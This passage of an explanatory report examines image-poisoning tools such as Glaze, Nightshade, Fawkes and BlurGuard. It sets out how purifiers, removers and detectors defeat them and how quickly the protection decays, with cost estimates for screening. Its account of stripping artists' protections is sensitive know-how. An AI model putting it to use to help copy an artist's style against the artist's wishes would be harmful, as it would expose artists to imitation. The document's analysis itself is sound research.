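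Noisy Upscaling and FLUX removed nearly all of it. The remaining differences from clean pictures are tiny, and the test covered only ten people and ten artists with four pictures each. Park and colleagues suggest adding generative purifiers to the training, which would not slow down the finished network, but they leave open whether this would work. Memory and random noise would still be obstacles, but the poisoner would have to deal with them only once.

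In the example with two frequency bands, planning for compression weakened the poison on uncompressed pictures. Here, training with random purifications strengthened the poison on unpurified faces, lowering the score from 0.100 to 0.070. Park and colleagues suspect that varying the purifications makes the perturbation less dependent on the exact weights of the denoiser, which change during fine-tuning.

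The protection also depends on which generator the trainer uses. The perturbations, which Park and colleagues computed with Stable Diffusion 1.5, worked almost as well on version 2.1, but on Stable Diffusion XL the score for faces rose to 0.461, compared with 0.662 for clean pictures. The five other tools tested this way gave no protection on Stable Diffusion XL.

Poison that survives light processing could matter most against a company that trains a base model, because the company may resize and compress its pictures without paying to run a generative purifier on each. However, Park and colleagues tested only personalization, and they didn't design their loss to replace one concept with another, which is what Nightshade does.

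### BlurGuard and natural-looking frequencies

A poisoner can also try to make a perturbation that purifiers in general will not remove. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a purifier replaces a picture with a more probable one nearby. If the poisoned picture is less probable than the original, a perfect purifier could move it back. The poisoned picture therefore has to look at least as natural as the original to people and be at least as probable under a model of images. This agrees with the Gaussian example, in which perturbations were hardest to remove where ordinary pictures vary most.

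Kim and colleagues found that existing tools add too much fine detail, even when people barely notice it. BlurGuard blurs the perturbation before adding it to the picture. A segmentation program first divides the picture into regions, about five on average. BlurGuard then finds the amount of blur for each region that minimizes

max over bands b of | log( P_b(x + δ) / P_b(x) ) |,

where P_b is the picture's energy in frequency band b. Finally, it keeps the blur fixed and computes δ, using the same formula as a penalty alongside an ordinary poisoning loss. Grass can then carry finer noise than a clear sky. AntiPure, another tool, also uses frequencies to resist diffusion purifiers, according to Guo and colleagues.

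Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard on 80 pictures edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They applied seven purifiers, including JPEG compression, Noisy Upscaling, IMPRESS, DiffPure and GrIDPure, and for each picture kept only the result worst for the poisoner. The table gives the FID between edits of the poisoned pictures and edits of the originals, so a higher number means more disruption.

| Tool | Not purified | Worst of seven purifiers | Share kept |
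|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% |
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% |

BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its effect after purification, but it was by far the weakest of the five methods against an editor who doesn't purify. Even after purification, it led AdvDM by only 10%. In the two-band example, a poisoner who plans only for compression likewise accepts a weaker effect without compression in exchange for a stronger one after it.

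BlurGuard's default loss comes from PhotoGuard. It did considerably better with Mist's loss, raising Mist's score after purification from 91.0 to 137.9. With AdvDM's loss, it raised AdvDM's score only from 98.3 to 101.8. In these tests, each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps out of 255. When Kim and colleagues halved that limit, BlurGuard and AdvDM scored almost the same after purification (84.4 and 83.3), although BlurGuard's changes were less visible.

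In an experiment more relevant to artists, Kim and colleagues used textual inversion to copy five historical painters. After the worst purification, the FID was 182 for BlurGuard, 177 for PhotoGuard, 194 for Mist and 170 for Glaze. BlurGuard was less visible than Mist (LPIPS 0.15 versus 0.24) and about as visible as Glaze. The blur therefore added little protection against copying a style. The comparison has no score for untreated paintings, so it doesn't show how much protection any of the tools still provided.

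### Does BlurGuard contradict the failed attempts?

BlurGuard reported success, while Pleimling and colleagues failed to make perturbations that survive their denoiser. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different purifiers. Pleimling and colleagues used general image-to-image models such as FLUX and GPT-4o, and none of BlurGuard's seven purifiers was a model of this kind. BlurGuard did test FLUX, but only as the editor the poison was meant to disrupt.

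Pleimling and colleagues put the purifier into the optimization, while BlurGuard changes the frequencies without simulating any purifier. Pleimling and colleagues also suggest that future protections use broad patterns, which is close to what BlurGuard does.

The results for Noisy Upscaling, which both Kim and colleagues and Park and colleagues tested, conflict more sharply. Both studies include PhotoGuard, which is not designed to withstand purification. In Kim and colleagues' test, PhotoGuard kept 45.6% of its effect after the most damaging of seven purifiers, one of which was Noisy Upscaling. In Park and colleagues' test, Noisy Upscaling alone removed all of PhotoGuard's effect, with scores of 0.413 for faces and 0.395 for art, compared with 0.408 and 0.402 for clean pictures.

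Kim and colleagues' test allowed somewhat larger pixel changes, up to 16 steps instead of 12, but their measure, FID, probably explains more of the difference in results. FID rises with any difference between the two sets of edits. If a purifier redraws the grass behind a dog, the edit may come out differently even though the poison is gone. Park and colleagues instead tested whether the generator had learned the person or the style. They also purified the clean pictures, so the purifier's own changes cancelled out.

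The purifiers' own changes can't account for all of BlurGuard's score. A variant with a quarter of the pixel limit scored only 28.6 after purification, so some purifiers change little by themselves. But a strong perturbation may need a heavier purifier, which would change the picture more.

The 92.9% therefore doesn't measure what share of an artist's protection survives. To measure that, researchers could treat artworks with BlurGuard, purify them with Noisy Upscaling and FLUX, and compare the resulting imitations with those from purified clean artworks. They could also use a version of BlurGuard based on Mist's loss, which did better in the editing test.

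### Protection differs from one artwork to another

The results so far are averages, but an artist wants to know whether a particular work is safe. In the user study of Noisy Upscaling, success varied widely between artists, but the raters may have varied too. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this variation without relying on raters for each comparison. They used 300 artworks and 54 combinations of poisoning method and strength (six methods at nine strengths). For each combination, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a single poisoned artwork and measured how well the model copied the style.

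Fine-tuning involves random choices, so the same artwork gives a different result each time. Kang and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds and found that scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between seeds. Works that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others. The differences remained when they compared equally visible perturbations.

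They used this regularity to build PATINA, a program that chooses a method and strength for each artwork. It poisons the work once as a trial, measures how several existing models respond, and predicts how much protection each of the 54 combinations would give. This takes about 28% of the computing time of one fine-tuning run. PATINA then picks the weakest perturbation predicted to pass a chosen threshold. Five people set the main threshold at the point where about half of the generated pictures no longer showed the style or were too distorted to use.

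With PATINA, 96.2% of artworks passed by one measure of style, compared with 82.2% when every work received the same treatment at the same average visibility. Most of the benefit went to the quarter of works that were hardest to protect, where the failure rate fell from 48.4% to 3.0%. PATINA achieved this by distributing existing perturbations better, without inventing a stronger one.

Noisy Upscaling undid much of this. Even at the highest strength, the best single method got only 47–55% of artworks past the threshold, depending on the measure. PATINA can warn artists when it predicts that a work will fail with every method. By the same measure of style, it gave this warning for 48% of the works. Of these, 33% passed anyway, compared with 74% of the others.

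It is surprising that about half still passed, because Noisy Upscaling left almost no protection in the tests of the protective diffusion model. Three researchers worked on both papers, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap. The strongest perturbations in the PATINA test changed each pixel value by up to 18 steps out of 255, compared with 12 in the other tests. Each model was also trained on one artwork instead of four, so it had no other works from which to learn the style. If the score compares purified poisoned works with unpurified originals, as its definition suggests, any damage from the upscaler would also count as protection.

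Passing is also a modest standard. If half of the generated pictures fail and the failures are independent, someone who generates five has a 97% chance of getting at least one usable picture in the artist's style. An artist who wants to make imitation impractical needs a much stricter threshold. Kang and colleagues also tested one at which about 80% of the pictures fail. Even without purification, PATINA left 22.8% of artworks below it by the same measure of style, at a higher average visibility.

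### The price of visibility and speed

A poisoner can often offset purification by strengthening the perturbation, but this makes it more visible. Park and colleagues measured how well their slow optimizer protected artworks at different limits on pixel changes. At 4 steps out of 255, the style score was 0.398, hardly different from the 0.414 for clean works. It fell to 0.248 at 8 steps and 0.157 at 12. At the 12-step limit, artworks treated by the finished network had an average LPIPS distance of 0.164 from the originals, more than three times the 0.05 that most artists surveyed for Glaze would accept. A photographer hiding a face from impersonators may accept more damage than a painter whose living depends on how the work looks.

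Fast poisoning also helps a trainer who wants to use pairs of clean and poisoned pictures to learn how to remove the poison. The protective diffusion model takes 1.04 seconds per picture, so one graphics card could make 100,000 pairs in about 29 hours, compared with about 104 days for Nightshade. Park and colleagues plan to release the trained network, which would let trainers run it as easily as artists can.

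This perturbation is effective because every poisoned picture pushes the denoiser's error in a similar direction, but that similarity could also make the perturbation easier to recognize. The network can also produce different perturbations for the same picture, which would make removal harder if the published picture doesn't reveal which one it carries. Park and colleagues did not test a detector or a remover trained on pairs, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

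## Successive versions of the tools and which side gains

An artist can't change the perturbation in copies of a picture that other people have already saved. A trainer with such a copy can try every current remover and, if none works, keep the file until a better remover appears. Researchers first studied this problem in facial recognition, where poisoning tools reached the public almost three years before Glaze did.

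### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes, which the University of Chicago released in July 2020, alters the photographs that people post of themselves. A company that collects the altered pictures should then fail to recognize the same people in ordinary photographs, such as those from a security camera. LowKey, which a different group released in January 2021, has the same purpose. In an article by the university's computer science department, Ben Zhao, one of the Fawkes team's leaders, predicted that companies would develop countermeasures in the short term but that such tools would have a lasting role. The team hoped to make facial recognition without consent harder and more expensive.

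A typical system keeps the features g(x′) of every picture x′ it has collected, where g is a feature extractor. For a new photograph x, it finds the stored picture with the smallest distance

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

and returns that person's name. Poisoning moves the stored features far from those of the person's ordinary photographs, so the closest stored picture belongs to someone else.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they poisoned all the collected pictures of one celebrity and measured how often the system misidentified that person in other, unaltered pictures. With a standard network called WebFace, the error rate was 8% without poison and between 55% and 77% with it, depending on the tool.

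The researchers then acted as a trainer who knows the poisoning tools. They ran the tools on pictures of up to 265 other people and fine-tuned WebFace for 500 steps to give the clean and poisoned versions of each picture the same name. After that, people who had poisoned their pictures were no harder to recognize than anyone else. The fine-tuning doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers started from a copy of WebFace that the makers of Fawkes had already trained to resist perturbations.

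The researchers also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people. On 20 other people, it reached 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall for both Fawkes and LowKey at full strength. A detector trained only on Fawkes also caught 99.8% of LowKey's pictures, but one trained only on LowKey caught 43.9% of Fawkes's. A detector may therefore catch pictures from a tool it wasn't trained on, but a trainer can't rely on this.

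### Waiting for a better model

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a trainer doesn't need to know about the tools. Better networks will come out anyway, and the trainer can apply them to pictures collected years earlier. A new network only has to resist the perturbations already in those pictures.

The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one network, WebFace, which its makers had used to compute the perturbations. Version 1.0, from April 2021, raised the error rate of a newer network to 100% and also fooled several other established ones. It failed against MagFace, a network from March 2021, and against a face recognizer built from CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match texts. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the CLIP-based recognizer, whose error rate was 16% on pictures altered by LowKey and about 8% on clean ones.

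MagFace and CLIP were both public before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The first version of Fawkes failed against networks older than it was. So these failures mostly show that a perturbation may not work on a network very different from the one used to compute it, whether or not that network is newer. Building the CLIP recognizer also took some skill, because ordinary fine-tuning on faces removed most of CLIP's resistance to the poison. The researchers restored it by blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

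A separate experiment by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues is a better test of whether waiting for newer models helps. They altered ordinary photographs to fool four image classifiers available in 2015, changing each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255. They then tested the pictures on 14 networks published later, six of which appear here.

| Network | Published | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
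|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ECA-ResNet-101 | October 2019 | 81% | 34% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The perturbations lost much of their effect over five years, but they still lowered the newest network's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Progress was also uneven, as the network from 2019 did worse than the one from 2018. A trainer who waits can therefore expect progress but can't know when it will be enough. The experiment also altered pictures shown to a classifier that had already been trained, whereas poison has to keep its effect through training.

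Updating a tool did little to protect people who had used an earlier version. Version 1.0 of Fawkes had fooled the network every time, but when half of a person's pictures carried the first version and half carried version 1.0, the network made errors only 6% of the time. It needed just one good match, which it found among the older pictures. For the same reason, a single unaltered photograph online greatly weakened the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that a company could use only pictures from before the first poisoning tools, since a system that has learned someone's face at 20 can still recognize them at 30.

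A few clean pictures do less to defeat protection against image generators. A generator learns a style from all its training pictures together, so someone copying a style needs a whole set of usable works. Most artists still rated Glaze successful when only a quarter of the works carried it. A company training a base model also can't rely on old pictures forever, because they don't show new products, places or fashions.

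### Releases since 2023

Thacker (2023), in *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’*, reported that the free trial version of Glaze came out on 16 March 2023 and version 1.0 on 28 June. The Glaze Project team added a web version in August for artists without powerful computers. Nightshade 1.0 followed on 18 January 2024. The only Nightshade update listed on the University of Chicago's download page, from 2 April 2024, fixes an error on Mac computers. If Nightshade's method has stayed the same, a remover trained on its output in 2024 should still work on pictures treated with it today.

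Glaze has changed more. Version 2.0 came out in spring 2024. The *Glaze Changelog* (2024) on Softpedia, a software download site, appears to list its changes under 15 April, but with the wrong version number. They include greater robustness against newer versions of Stable Diffusion, especially for smooth art such as cartoons, and less noticeable alterations to the pictures. Zhao told VentureBeat that Glaze 2 gave stronger protection than Glaze 1.

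Hönig and colleagues had just finished the user study of Glaze 1.1.1 in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* when a new version came out. They tried it on cartoon-style works by Stas Voloshin because Glaze's makers had claimed the most improvement for such art in the release notes. At the highest setting, the changes to the images were more visible than before, but imitations made after Noisy Upscaling were still almost perfect. The second version of Mist gave the same result. The tests used one artist and no independent raters, and the Glaze team agrees that smooth, flat art is the most vulnerable to this method. The results show that the update didn't solve the problem for this kind of art, but they can't establish how well it protects textured paintings.

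In its own tests, the Glaze team found that Noisy Upscaling had "some impact" on version 2.0. It responded in June 2024 with version 2.1, which it describes as "short term tweaks" to be followed by a stronger update. The team says version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, by an amount that varies between styles and artists. Hönig and colleagues write that it protects against the specific attacks in their paper. Neither group published ratings of imitations made from version 2.1 pictures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. GLEAN, which was trained partly on image pairs made with version 2.1, followed later in 2024.

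LightShed, the remover that reached 99.98% recall on Nightshade, became public the following year. The University of Cambridge published *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) on 23 June, about 17 months after Nightshade's release. LightShed's team then presented it at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, according to TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025).

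The newest release on the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* page is Glaze 2.2 for Windows, which the team describes only as supporting new Nvidia graphics cards. The page lists no further change to the protection and no replacement for Nightshade. Other research groups developed the 2026 methods that account for purification.

There is no public evidence of whether companies that train commercial generators screen for Nightshade, clean or discard the poisoned pictures they find, or have ever had a model damaged. A company that described its filter would help poisoners get around it and might draw attention to pictures it had collected without permission, and a company with a damaged model would hardly want to publicize it. The millions of downloads show that many people wanted the tools, but not how many poisoned pictures ended up in training data.

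### How protection decays

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe poisoning as a game played in rounds. The poisoner chooses a perturbation and publishes the picture, and the trainer can choose a response in any later round. Let M_t be the set of methods available to the trainer at time t, and let P(m, y) be the protection that a published picture y still has after method m. If the trainer can recognize the best result, the picture's protection is

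min over m in M_t of P(m, y).

Trainers keep their old methods when new ones appear, so M_t only grows. The minimum can therefore only stay the same or fall.

Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a new remover defeats a given version of a tool. The chance that the version still works after five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If artists had used many versions that failed independently, about 17% of their pictures would still be protected. If they had all used the same version, most of their pictures would probably keep or lose protection together, because a remover that works on one picture usually works on many others. One method can also defeat several tools, as Noisy Upscaling largely did with Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

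Judging by the short history of these tools, a 30% yearly chance of failure may be too low. Noisy Upscaling appeared about 15 months after Glaze, and LightShed about 17 months after Nightshade. Two failures in 32 months of combined use is a rate of 0.75 a year, or a 53% chance of failure in any one year. At that rate, only about 2% of pictures would still be protected after five years. However, two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and neither remover restored every picture perfectly.

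Publication dates may also make the tools look more durable than they were. Hönig and colleagues point out that their best methods use only techniques that predate the tools, so a capable copyist could have defeated Glaze from the beginning. If existing methods have an even chance of defeating a new version on the day of its release, the 17% in the example falls to about 8%.

### What an update can and can't repair

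A new version of a tool protects an artist's later works better if it is stronger than the old one. The Glaze team also expects artists to treat their old pictures again and replace them online. This helps against a copyist who starts looking after the replacement and finds only the newly treated pictures. It does not protect files that trainers have already saved, copies in web archives, or pictures that other people have reposted.

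Regular updates have a less obvious weakness. Suppose an artist publishes 20 works a year, enough for someone to copy the style, and each version has a 30% chance of failing each year. The artist can keep using the first version or switch to a new one every year. If the versions fail independently and are equally strong, the results are as follows.

| Time since the first works | One version: chance that 20 works are exposed | One version: average number exposed | New version each year: chance that 20 works are exposed | New version each year: average number exposed |
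|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 6 of 20 | 30% | 6 of 20 |
| 2 years | 51% | 20 of 40 | 66% | 16 of 40 |
| 3 years | 66% | 39 of 60 | 88% | 29 of 60 |
| 5 years | 83% | 83 of 100 | 99.5% | 61 of 100 |

Switching versions reduces the average number of exposed works, but it makes a copyist more likely to find 20 exposed works, because only one version has to fail. The mixture of two Fawkes versions failed in much the same way. Updating looks better if each version is much harder to defeat than the last. It also looks better if the artist's style changes, since the 20 works the copyist can use may be in a style the artist no longer uses.

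Replacing old pictures could even help a trainer who has kept the earlier copies. If the two published versions are y₁ = x + δ₁ and y₂ = x + δ₂, their average is

x + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2.

If the two perturbations are equally strong and unrelated, averaging the two poisoned images halves the squared error and requires no knowledge of the tool. If both versions pull the picture towards the same style, averaging doesn't remove the part the perturbations share. This calculation covers only pixels, and testing whether the features also recover would require a training run.

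The Glaze Project keeps its program's code secret to slow trainers down. This hinders anyone trying to trace exactly how the program computes a perturbation, but the makers of a removal network only have to run the program on their own pictures, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with Fawkes and LowKey. The project also says that Glaze works differently on each artwork, yet GLEAN and LightShed both learned patterns that carried over to new pictures.

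Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested that secret random settings for each user might prevent this, because a network that had learned to resist one person's perturbations might fail on another's. None of the tools they tested worked this way, and they considered the design an open problem. Even if someone solved it, a trainer could wait for a general model that isn't affected.

### Protection that only raises costs

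The Glaze Project calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and hopes it will help artists until laws and regulations catch up. MediaNama (2024) reports a similar warning about Nightshade and quotes its makers, who want to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" so that paying artists for licences becomes a reasonable alternative. By this reasoning, a tool that trainers can defeat is still useful if doing so is expensive enough.

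For a large company, the cost of processing the pictures may be small. One second of graphics-card time for each of a billion pictures comes to about 278,000 hours, which a thousand cards would finish in 12 days. Shan and colleagues' figures for training Stable Diffusion imply a price of about $4 an hour, so the bill would be about $1.1 million. That is nearly twice what they estimate the first version of Stable Diffusion cost to train, but only about a tenth of a cent per picture. On cost alone, the company would prefer a licence only if it were cheaper than processing.

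A slower remover makes the argument stronger. At a minute per picture, about the speed of EditorClean, cleaning a billion pictures would cost $67 million, or 7 cents each. But the company can screen the pictures first. If a detector takes a hundredth of a second per picture and flags 1% of them, screening all billion would cost about $11,000. Cleaning the 10 million flagged pictures at a minute each would cost another $670,000, while discarding them would cost almost nothing.

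Screening also removes the poisoners' large advantage in computing time, which depends on trainers not knowing which pictures to clean. Suppose that 1 picture in 10,000 carries Nightshade in a collection of 1 billion. Artists would need 2,500 hours of computing time to poison those 100,000 pictures at a minute and a half each. Cleaning the whole collection at one second per picture would take the company 111 times as long. Screening it with the fast detector would take only about 2,800 hours, roughly as long as the poisoning.

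The case that poisoners gain is stronger when their tools are private. A company can train a detector on images made with Glaze and Nightshade, but it can't make training examples with an unreleased tool. Because a hundred or so poisoned pictures may be enough to damage what a model has learned about a concept, the company has to worry about every picture it collects without permission, including those that pass its filters.

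A company can limit the damage by keeping the model from before the update and testing the new one before release. Generating ten test pictures for each of the 22,833 English words in LAION-Aesthetic's captions would take one graphics card 127 hours, at two seconds per picture, and cost about $500. An automatic check should detect when "dog" produces cats, but it may miss subtle damage to the model's imitation of an illustrator's style. It also doesn't identify the responsible pictures, so the company may have to leave out all the new pictures of a damaged concept. Fear of private poison could therefore cost more than the processing, but nobody outside the companies knows whether that fear affects what they collect.

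Poisoners also gain if a picture matters most when it is new. Let λ be the yearly rate at which protection fails and r the yearly rate at which the harm from copying declines. If copying would do harm from the day of publication, the share of the total harm that the tool prevents is

r / (r + λ).

A 30% yearly chance of failure corresponds to λ ≈ 0.36 and leaves only 17% of the pictures protected after five years. If the harm halves every year (r ≈ 0.69), the tool still prevents 66% of the total harm. If the harm halves every ten years, the tool prevents only 16%. An illustration for a current news story may lose its value at the faster rate. A personal style probably loses its value much more slowly, because the artist develops it over many years and a copyist can use old works.

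The Glaze team compares its tool with virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison supports the point that imperfect security can be worthwhile. But a spam filter examines each message before acting on it, and old spam matters little once the user has deleted it. An artist has to commit to a perturbation before seeing the trainer's method. Encryption is closer in this respect, since someone can store an encrypted message for years and read it once the code is broken.

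Both sides thus expect particular versions to fail eventually, but they disagree about whether temporary protection helps artists. That depends partly on what artists would do without it. Many have to show their work online to find customers, and a tool that stops some copyists helps them, though it takes some computing time and slightly alters their pictures. Hönig and colleagues warn that other artists may trust the tool and publish works they would otherwise have kept offline. If the protection fails, those artists are worse off than if the tool had never existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised the same concern about people who post photographs of themselves. Neither group measured how many people change their behaviour in this way.

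### Companies and individual copyists

A company training a base model can avoid poisoned pictures without recovering any originals. It can discard pictures that a detector flags, or use collections from before March 2023, which predate the public releases of Glaze and Nightshade. A model trained only on those collections would not cover later events and products, but the company can buy licences for newer pictures.

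Nightshade's makers want companies to license images, so a company that did so because of the poison would be a success for them. But companies can also choose licensing for other reasons, such as the risk of copyright lawsuits. Before Nightshade came out, for example, Getty Images introduced a generator trained on pictures it had the right to use.

A company may also benefit from ordinary progress, even if it does nothing to counter a particular tool. The evidence for generators is mixed. Five tools lost their effect on Stable Diffusion XL in Park and colleagues' tests, but Nightshade usually still worked on other generators, though these all dated from about the same period. A company that changes its encoder may escape most of the old poison, and it can test this beforehand by applying Nightshade to a few hundred of its own pictures and training on them.

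Someone who wants to copy a particular artist can't replace that artist's pictures with licensed ones by someone else, and can't discard many because there may be only 20. But even a slow method that takes a minute per picture would cost only about $1.30 for all 20, at $4 an hour. The copyist can also inspect every result and try another method if the first one fails.

The deterrent for such a person is therefore mostly the trouble of learning what to do. That trouble may stop many casual copyists who would otherwise upload an artist's pictures straight to an easy online service. It will stop fewer once someone builds purification into the service, because users then won't need to know that the pictures were poisoned.
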